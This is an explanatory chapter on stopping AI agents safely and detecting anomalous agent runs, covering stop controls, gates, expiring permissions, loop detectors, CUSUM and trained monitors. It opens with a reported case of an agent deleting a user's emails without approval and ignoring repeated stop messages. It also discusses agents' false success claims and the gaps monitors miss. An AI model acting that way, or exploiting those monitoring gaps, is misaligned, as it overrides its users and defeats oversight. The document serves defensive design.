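In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails without her approval. She told it to stop three times within about two minutes, first with "Do not do that" and finally with "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot of the chat.

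Yue said the agent had started because her inbox was so large that the harness summarised the earlier conversation, and the summary left out her instruction to wait.

OpenClaw treated a typed message as a stop command only if the whole message matched a phrase on a list, which is probably why it failed to stop. According to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026), a test version numbered February 24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, which suggests that neither had worked before. The whole message still had to match.

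Any other message goes to the model as ordinary conversation. Depending on the settings, the message waits until the run ends or joins the run in progress. Joining is now the default, but OpenClaw lets tools that are already running finish before the model sees the message. The message then stops the run only if the model interprets it as a request to stop and acts on it.

A stop command should go to the harness instead. In the coding tool Replit, a user's queued messages wait until the agent's turn ends, but a separate Stop button interrupts the turn (Replit, *Message Queue*). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building stop controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. The shop's stop button should cut off the payment and email tools and work from the manager's phone.

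### Actions that land after the stop

Even a proper stop command may not stop an action that has already begun. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks using small programs without a language model. In every framework, at least one kind of tool could finish its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The framework had stopped waiting for the tool, but the tool was still running. Some tools written so that Python could interrupt them stopped cleanly.

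Timeouts varied more between frameworks. With LangGraph and Microsoft's Agent Framework, actions could take effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK didn't allow a timeout on a tool it couldn't interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but keeps them from relying on a limit that won't hold.

These tests show that the problem can happen but don't measure how often. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports the same problem in a complete harness. Its developers pressed Ctrl-C to stop a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command finished and took effect in all three trials. If the model receives such a message when the run resumes, it may repeat the action. The harness should distinguish an action that never started from one whose outcome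 is unknown.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. Once somebody cancels the run, the gate blocks any action that still arrives from it. In the tests it blocked every violation, but only for tools with no other route to the outside world, so in the shop only the gate should have the bank password. The gate still can't recall a request that the bank has already received.

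### Four ways to stop

The best way to stop depends on what a half-finished action would leave behind.

| Way of stopping | What happens | Main danger | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate kill | The process ends at once | A half-finished action | A file edit |
| Pause | The harness saves the run's state and starts nothing new | The facts change before the run resumes | A wait for a person |
| Finish at the next safe point | The current action finishes, then the run stops | The current action never finishes | A payment batch |
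| Stop and undo | The harness or database restores the earlier state | Newer changes disappear too | A database migration |

The harness can kill a file edit at any moment if it has kept the previous version, because the worst result is a damaged file that somebody has to restore.

A payment batch is at a safe point when the outcome of every payment is known. Suppose the manager stops the café owner's ten refunds while the bank is processing the fourth. Stopping immediately leaves three refunds paid and a fourth that might have gone through. Waiting a few seconds for the bank's reply leaves four paid and six not started, which is much easier to hand over.

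The wait needs its own timeout because the bank might never reply. If the 96 seconds run out, the harness should end the run and mark the fourth refund as unknown. It should then look up the payment by its key instead of resending it, because resending would pay the refund if the bank never received the first request.

A database migration changes how a database stores its records, for example by splitting each customer's name into two fields. If it stops halfway, some records have one field and others have two, and the software that uses the database may not be able to read them all. Many databases can treat a migration as a single transaction, so stopping it early undoes every change. If the migration is too large for that, it should process the records in blocks and stop only between blocks. Restoring a backup is the last resort, because it also removes any orders that arrived after the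 backup.

The agent has to prepare to stop safely before it starts. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for precautions before irreversible steps in case of a crash or a request to stop. These include making a backup, doing a trial run and recording how to reverse each action.

Khan found that in all five frameworks that can require approval beforehand, a second action in the same step could go ahead while the first waited for a person. For example, if the agent requested a $900 payment and an email announcing it in the same reply, the email could go out while the manager was still deciding about the payment. In tasks designed to encourage such combinations, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models. In more ordinary customer-service tests, the models made changes one at a time. The harness should hold every action in a step until the manager has decided.

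Resuming can also repeat work. LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so the step resends any email it sent before the pause unless the email has an idempotency key. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause that ends when a condition is met or an optional timer runs out. If the timer runs out first, the harness should apply the shop's default for unanswered approvals.

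How to stop an agent also depends on the reason for stopping it. If the agent is sending money to a thief, the manager should cut off the payment tool at once, even if that leaves the outcome of one payment unknown, because several more wrong payments would be worse. The Singapore Consensus recommends a range of responses, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and finally shutting it down. It also makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary.

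### Work that outlives the run

Stopping the main agent doesn't necessarily stop what it has started. A sub-agent may still be working through a list of refunds, an email may be scheduled for tomorrow, and a program may be running on a rented server. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls of several frameworks, notes that in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received messages continue working after a stop.

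OpenAI's Model Spec requires an agent to ensure that its sub-agents obey requests to stop, but a sub-agent that has lost contact with the main agent won't receive the request. The harness therefore needs a list of everything a run starts, including anything its sub-agents start. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking all such processes and having a safe way to resume them if the stop was a mistake.

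When a user stops a whole session, OpenClaw cancels waiting requests before active ones. Cancelling an active request first could let the next one in the queue start.

Permissions that expire unless renewed protect against processes missing from the list. Suppose permission to make payments lasts five minutes, and the harness renews it every minute while the run is healthy. After a stop, the harness no longer renews it, so a forgotten sub-agent can't pay anybody once the five minutes are up. At one $80 refund every ten seconds, the sub-agent could still pay out $2,400 in that time, or $1,000 if the daily limit applies. A one-minute permission, renewed every 20 seconds, would reduce this to $480. The shop can choose the length based on how much harm a stray process could do.

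The disadvantage of a short-lived permission is that every agent loses access to payments if the renewal service fails for a minute. Urgent safety warnings therefore need a separate permission, just as they need a separate budget. *The Law of Stop* (2026) mentions a proposal to apply expiring permissions to hardware, using AI chips that would need occasional authorization to keep operating.

Expiry works only if something checks the permission when the action happens. A delayed email already at an outside mail service will go out unless the harness cancels it there. GitHub's expiry setting for scheduled workflows prevents further runs after a chosen date or number of hours, but it doesn't interrupt a run that has already started.

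### What the law and developers require

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a system that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a "safe state" (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Killing an agent's process immediately might not satisfy this if it left a database half-converted.

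These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them. For uses such as employment, education and credit assessment, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts the delay at 12 months, which makes the new date August 2, 2028. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but an agent that assesses customers for credit could be.

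The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires a shutdown timer for every task an agent handles on its own, whatever the risk. The timer applies even if continuing seems to be in the user's interest. The Model Spec doesn't set its length. Based on the shop's records, five minutes of working time seems reasonable for an ordinary refund.

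## Detecting abnormal runs and responding to them

A faulty agent can stay within every budget and timeout. For example, a model update might make the refund agent pay claims that it would have questioned last week, while each run stays quick and cheap. To notice the change, the shop needs an anomaly trigger, which compares the agent's behaviour with normal runs and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. The shop can set the trigger from its records, without using the model's confidence. But bad runs are rare, so most alarms are false, and it is usually better to pause a run after an alarm than to end it.

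### What the harness can measure

| Signal | Refund case |
|---|---|
| Repeated identical calls | The agent reads order 4417 four times and gets the same record |
| Error rate | Half the calls to the order database fail |
| Spending rate | The agent spends 40 cents in a minute, when a whole case usually costs 6 cents |
| Unusual tool or destination | The agent emails an address that appears on no order |
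| Unusual order of calls | The agent pays before it has read the order |
| Mismatch between task and actions | The customer asks for a new lid, and the agent changes their delivery address |

The harness can detect the first three signals with counters and the fourth with a list of known tools and addresses. It needs many recorded runs to recognise an unusual order of calls. It usually needs a model that can process both the task and the actions to judge whether the actions suit the task.

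*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) distinguishes two ways of finding break-ins on a computer network. Anomaly detection treats anything unusual as suspect, while policy detection looks for behaviour already defined as undesirable. The shop should write a policy for any fault it can describe in advance, and use anomaly detection for faults that nobody thought to describe. For example, the rule "Never pay before reading the order" belongs in a gate on the payment tool, where it works every time.

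### Detecting loops

Loops are the easiest anomaly to define exactly. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a detector that is on by default. It checks everything since the user's last message and flags the run as stuck if it finds one of these patterns.

| Pattern | Count that triggers it |
|---|---|
| The same action with the same result | 4 times |
| The same action with an error each time | 3 times |
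| Messages from the agent with no user input or real progress | 3 in a row |
| Two action-and-result pairs that alternate | 6 cycles |

It also flags repeated errors caused by a conversation that has grown too long for the model. When it compares two actions, it ignores ID numbers and running costs but includes the agent's stated reasoning, so a stuck agent that rewords its reasoning each time may not match the first pattern.

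The detector in *Module loop_detector*, from another agent framework, covers a case that exact matching misses. It triggers when an agent calls the same tool five times with different inputs and gets the same result each time. For example, the refund agent might try five spellings of a customer's name and find no record for any of them.

Some repetition is legitimate. If the agent checks every hour whether the warehouse has scanned a parcel, it will get the same answer many times. PraisonAI, which also makes agent software, advises developers to raise the limits or switch off the relevant detector for such work. OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models, lets developers choose which inputs count as "the same" and set a different response for each tool.

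The shop should set these counts according to the consequences of a repeated call. Four identical reads of an order waste a few cents, so a limit of four is fine. A second request for the same payment already deserves attention because it suggests that the agent has lost track of the case, even though the idempotency key prevents the customer from getting the money twice.

### A fixed limit and a running sum

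Other signals vary from day to day even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the refund agent normally pays 70% of claims, with a daily standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The simplest trigger is a fixed threshold, such as an alarm whenever the daily rate exceeds 85%, which is three standard deviations above the average. If the daily rates are independent and follow a bell curve, a false alarm occurs about once in 740 days.

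Now suppose the update raises the average to 75%. At 200 claims a day, the shop would pay ten extra refunds a day, all of which could be mistakes. The 85% limit is still two standard deviations above the new average, so the shop would wait 44 days on average for an alarm.

A running sum detects such a change sooner. The statistician E. S. Page published the method, now called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. Each day, the shop expresses the figure as z, the number of standard deviations above normal. It subtracts an allowance k and adds the result to the sum, which can't fall below zero:

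Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. By default, the statistics program JMP sets k to half the shift the user wants to detect, so k is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. Here h is 4, and the update takes effect on day 4.

| Day | Claims paid | z | z − k | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 72% | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
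| 4 | 76% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 78% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 73% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 77% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 75% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 76% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 (alarm) |

No single day came close to 85%. With these settings, the sum gives a false alarm about once in 340 days and detects the shift after about eight days on average. A one-day limit with the same rate of false alarms would take about 25 days to detect it.

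The fixed threshold catches big jumps faster. If the share went to 90% overnight, the 85% limit would catch it that day, but the sum would reach only 3.5 and take a second day to catch it. Both need almost no resources to run, so the shop should use both.

### Learning what normal runs look like

Monitoring a single run requires tracking more than one figure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) presents a monitor that learns only from healthy runs. At each step, software turns what just happened into a few dozen numbers. Some describe the text, some describe how uncertain the model was about its tokens, and others describe the action, such as which tool the agent called and whether the call failed.

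A simple model learns to predict each step's numbers from the steps before it. In a new run, a step's "surprise" is the gap between the predicted and actual numbers, relative to the gaps in healthy runs. The monitor feeds this surprise into a CUSUM (cumulative sum), with separate sums for text, token uncertainty and actions so that normal readings in two of them can't hide an anomaly in the third. The highest sum is the run's score.

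To set the alarm level, Dubey scored healthy runs that the model had not trained on, took the highest score from each, and chose a level that only 5% of those highest scores exceeded. For the refund agent, such a model would learn that a payment usually follows a lookup. A second lookup of the same order would be slightly surprising, and a fifth would push the sum over the alarm level.

Training the monitor took 1.7 seconds, and scoring takes about 0.2 milliseconds per step. When Dubey removed token uncertainty, a measure of the model's confidence, from four sets of runs, the monitor ranked them just as well from the model's actions alone.

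Dubey then introduced faults into live runs. Across nine collections of runs, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops and between 17% and 100% of cascading tool errors. It caught at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document, because the agent carried on as usual with the wrong facts.

### Three trained detectors

The detectors in this table use more elaborate models. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall.

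| Detector and test | Anomalies caught | Sound runs flagged | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic agent | 96% | 3% | Not reported |
| TraceAegis, purchasing agent | 93% | 7% | Not reported |
| Trajectory Guard, altered plans | 91% | 5% | 32 milliseconds |
| Trajectory Guard, outside failure logs | 86% and 92% | Not tested | 32 milliseconds |
| TrajAD, altered runs | 82% | About 17% | Not reported |

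In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of two agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that files purchase requests. TraceAegis learns which tools normally come before which others. A language model then summarises the conditions for each sequence, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A new run has to pass a check of its tool order and then a check of its conditions.

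Half the abnormal runs came from improper requests or malicious tool results, and their steps were in an unfamiliar order. The other half followed a familiar order but had slightly altered content, such as a patient with foot pain being sent to the ear, nose and throat department. The results in the table are for TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, TraceAegis wrongly flagged 36% of the clinic's normal runs. In a separate exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 sequences that testers had tampered with.

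*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a small network trained on 5,752 good plans. One part of the network checks whether a plan suits the task. Another compresses the list of steps and tries to rebuild it, which it does more accurately for familiar sequences. Advani made test anomalies by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good plans. For example, a plan for changing a customer's phone contract gained the step "Search for new applications to download". The network took 32 milliseconds per plan and was at least 17 times faster than the language models Advani used as judges, but it did worse on plans of more than ten steps.

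In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a language model with 4 billion parameters on 63,484 runs, half of them abnormal. To make each abnormal run, they changed one step in a correct run and had a strong model write the rest as if the agent had carried on from the mistake. The changes included faulty reasoning, pointless detours, and continuing after the task was finished or had become impossible. The trained model identified the exact step that went wrong, and what was wrong with it, in 54% of cases, up from 6% before training.

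### Altered runs and real failures

All three detectors did well mainly on artificial anomalies. People who checked a sample of TrajAD's training data agreed with 96% of the labels, so the altered runs contain the intended errors, but those errors may not be typical of how agents fail. A detector might also learn to recognise the style of the model that wrote the altered steps, and Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity. The outside logs are a better test of Trajectory Guard, but they contain no sound runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

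Dubey compared the two kinds of failure. In 30 runs with no introduced faults, the agents failed 11 times. Seven runs ended without an answer, three contained invented counts, and one mixed in unsupported material. The monitor caught one of the three runs with invented counts. Its AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to rate failed runs as more normal than sound ones. Even after Dubey recalibrated it for these runs, it flagged 36% of the sound ones. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but the contrast with the introduced faults is large.

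A five-line check of whether a run had ended with an actual answer caught all seven silent failures, with no false alarms. In a larger comparison, Dubey tested two exact checks. One recalculates the agent's stated total from its tool results, and the other confirms that the agent made every required call.

| Method, on the same runs | Failures caught | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
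| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

On 120 later runs, the two checks caught 93% of failures and again flagged no sound runs (0 of 64). The earlier and later results together are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.3%. The agents used small open models whose mistakes were often in arithmetic, and stronger agents may fail in ways these checks miss. Still, before it trains anything, the shop should build the exact checks, which can compare the refund with the order record and confirm that a payment exists.

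### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 cases and 10 of them go badly wrong. A monitor catches 90% of bad runs and flags 1% of sound ones. It raises 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real, it would have to flag fewer than one sound run in a thousand.

Published tests contain so many anomalies that they can't show how often alarms would be false when anomalies are rare. In the clinic test, half the runs were abnormal, and about 97% of TraceAegis's alarms were real. If only 10 in 10,000 runs were abnormal, about 3% of its alarms would be real at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

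Checking every step makes a false alarm more likely over a run. If a sound step has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, and the steps are independent, a sound run of 100 steps has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of at least one. An operator who ended every flagged run would lose almost a tenth of the sound ones. Dubey's method avoids this by setting the alarm level from the highest score in each whole run.

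Axelsson made the same argument about computer break-ins. He imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even if a detector catches all 20 and gives a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits detectors more than the detection rate does. He also expected a security officer who keeps getting false alarms to start ignoring every alarm.

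Real false-alarm rates can be far above 1%. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which general monitoring rules flagged 29.3% of harmless agent runs. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) mentions a trained detector that flagged 66.7% of harmless activity.

Requiring two signals at once can greatly reduce false alarms. If two monitors each catch 90% of bad runs, each flag 1% of sound ones and make independent errors, both will flag 81% of the bad runs and only one sound run in 10,000. If one run in 1,000 is bad, about 89% of the joint alarms would be real. Dreadnode's agent software lets developers combine conditions with "and" or "or". But errors are seldom independent. A slow order database, for example, would raise the error rate and lengthen the run at the same time, so two alarms would be little better than one.

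### Matching the response to the evidence

An alarm that is correct only 8% of the time can still be useful, depending on how the harness responds. Suppose a bad run would lose the shop $90 through a wrong refund. Having an employee check a paused run costs $2, and having one take over the case costs $5.

| Response to the alarm | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Log it and carry on | $7.20 (8% of $90) |
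| Pause, check, and take over only the bad cases | $2.40 ($2, and 8% of $5) |
| End the run and take over every case | $5.00 |

Pausing is the best choice here. Ending the run without a check becomes better only when more than 60% of alarms are real.

Whether to react to an alarm depends on how much a bad run would cost. If it would cost $90, pausing is better than continuing if at least 2.4% of alarms are real. For a wrong help article that would cost $10, the threshold is 40%, so the shop should only log most alarms. For a wholesale refund that would cost $9,990, the threshold is 0.02%, so almost any alarm justifies a pause.

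These figures assume that the employee recognises every bad run. If the employee catches fewer than about 62% of them, ending the run costs less than pausing it. Testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6%, and at that rate pausing costs more than ignoring the alarm. The pause screen should therefore show what set off the alarm and what the agent was about to do.

The shop could match signals and responses like this.

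| Response | Signal | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A run takes twice as many steps as usual | Somebody reads a sample of such runs each week |
| Slow down | Payments arrive six times as fast as usual | The harness sends one a minute instead of one every ten seconds |
| Remove a permission | The agent tries to email an address that is on no order | It can read orders and draft emails but not send anything |
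| Pause | The agent proposes a refund after an unusual sequence of lookups | An employee checks the case before any money leaves |
| Terminate | The agent keeps requesting a payment that the bank has confirmed | The run ends at the next safe point, and an employee takes over |

Slowing the agent down gives a manager time to respond. If that takes five minutes, the agent makes about five payments instead of thirty. Removing a permission disrupts a sound run less than pausing it would, because the agent can continue with work that doesn't need that permission. In the last row, the evidence for ending the run is an exact comparison with the bank's records, which is much stronger than a high anomaly score.

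Responses can also escalate. *Module loop_detector* describes warning first, then blocking the call, and finally ending the loop. OpenRouter's software can switch to a stronger model for the next turn and then return to the cheaper one, with a limit on how often it does this. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for alarms about possible intruders, as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all.

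Another option is to return to an earlier step and try again. When one of Dubey's exact checks failed, the harness returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step. Retrying alone fixed 16% of the wrong runs. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it the right answer, fixed 45% and raised overall success from 52% to 73%. If a tool was at fault, retrying produced the same bad result. The refund agent can safely repeat lookups this way, but going back doesn't undo a payment.

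Whoever reviews an alarm should also check the steps before it, because detectors often miss the first mistake. In one case from *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), a detector trained on successful runs flagged step 6 but missed the actual cause, step 5, which scored just below the threshold.

### When "normal" changes

A trigger compares the agent's current behavior with its past behavior, so any change to the agent or its work can make the comparison wrong. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists things that can change, including the users' prompts, the model, the documents the agent retrieves and its tools.

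A monitor can stop working as soon as the model changes. Dubey calibrated one on runs by Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. It flagged 75% of the healthy runs and ranked runs barely better than chance (AUROC 0.527). Recalibrating it on Llama's runs raised its AUROC to 0.885. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o-mini detected 6 of 18 deliberate changes in conversations with one other model and 1 of 18 with another. A simpler threshold rule detected more but raised alarms in up to half of the conversations where nothing had changed.

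Detectors of false success claims go out of date too. Advani trained one on runs by 2024 models, and its AUROC on newer models' runs was 0.73, compared with about 0.83 for a detector trained on the newer runs. When a detector trained on airline cases was used on retail cases, or vice versa, 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind restored most of its accuracy.

After changing the model, a tool or the instructions, the shop should therefore let the monitor log alarms without acting on them until it has a new baseline. Collecting 299 sound runs, the same number as for a budget cap, takes about a day and a half. During that time, the shop can require approval for payments the agent would normally make alone. *AgentTether* (2026) tries to make a baseline last longer by learning the general structure of 21,143 successful runs, such as the order of calls and their outcomes, rather than how particular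 tools are used.

If the baseline updates automatically, gradual changes can go unnoticed. Suppose a fault raises the share of claims the agent pays by one percentage point a week. If the shop compares each week only with the one before, it may never get an alarm, even though after ten weeks the agent is paying 80% of claims instead of 70%. The shop should also compare current figures with a fixed period in which somebody checked the refunds.

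Drift requires a different response from one strange run. If the running sum over all claims raises an alarm, pausing a single case won't help. The shop should lower the agent's payment limit or return to the previous model, then check a sample of recent refunds. It may find that the agent is working properly and a faulty batch of grinders has led to more genuine claims.

### Harm that looks normal, and good work that looks strange

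Some of the worst mistakes leave no unusual trace. If the agent confuses order 4417 with order 4471 and both are for $80 grinders, it uses the usual tools in the usual sequence and pays a usual amount. Dubey notes that a monitor of this kind can't detect a wrong but plausible number without something external to compare it with. On unsafe runs that another team had collected, the monitor caught 51% of those in which the agent used excessive permissions but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information. To catch the mixed-up order, the shop needs the gate that compares the payment with the customer's claim.

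The opposite error is a false alarm on new or rare work. The first time the shop recalls a product, the agent may email 300 customers in an hour, which it has never done before. A monitor trained on ordinary weeks would flag this run as unusual, even though it is legitimate. The shop can register planned work with the harness in advance, with its own limits and an end date. It can't do this for emergencies, so an anomaly alarm should never hold back the approved warning about an overheating grinder. The harness should just log the alarm for somebody to read later.
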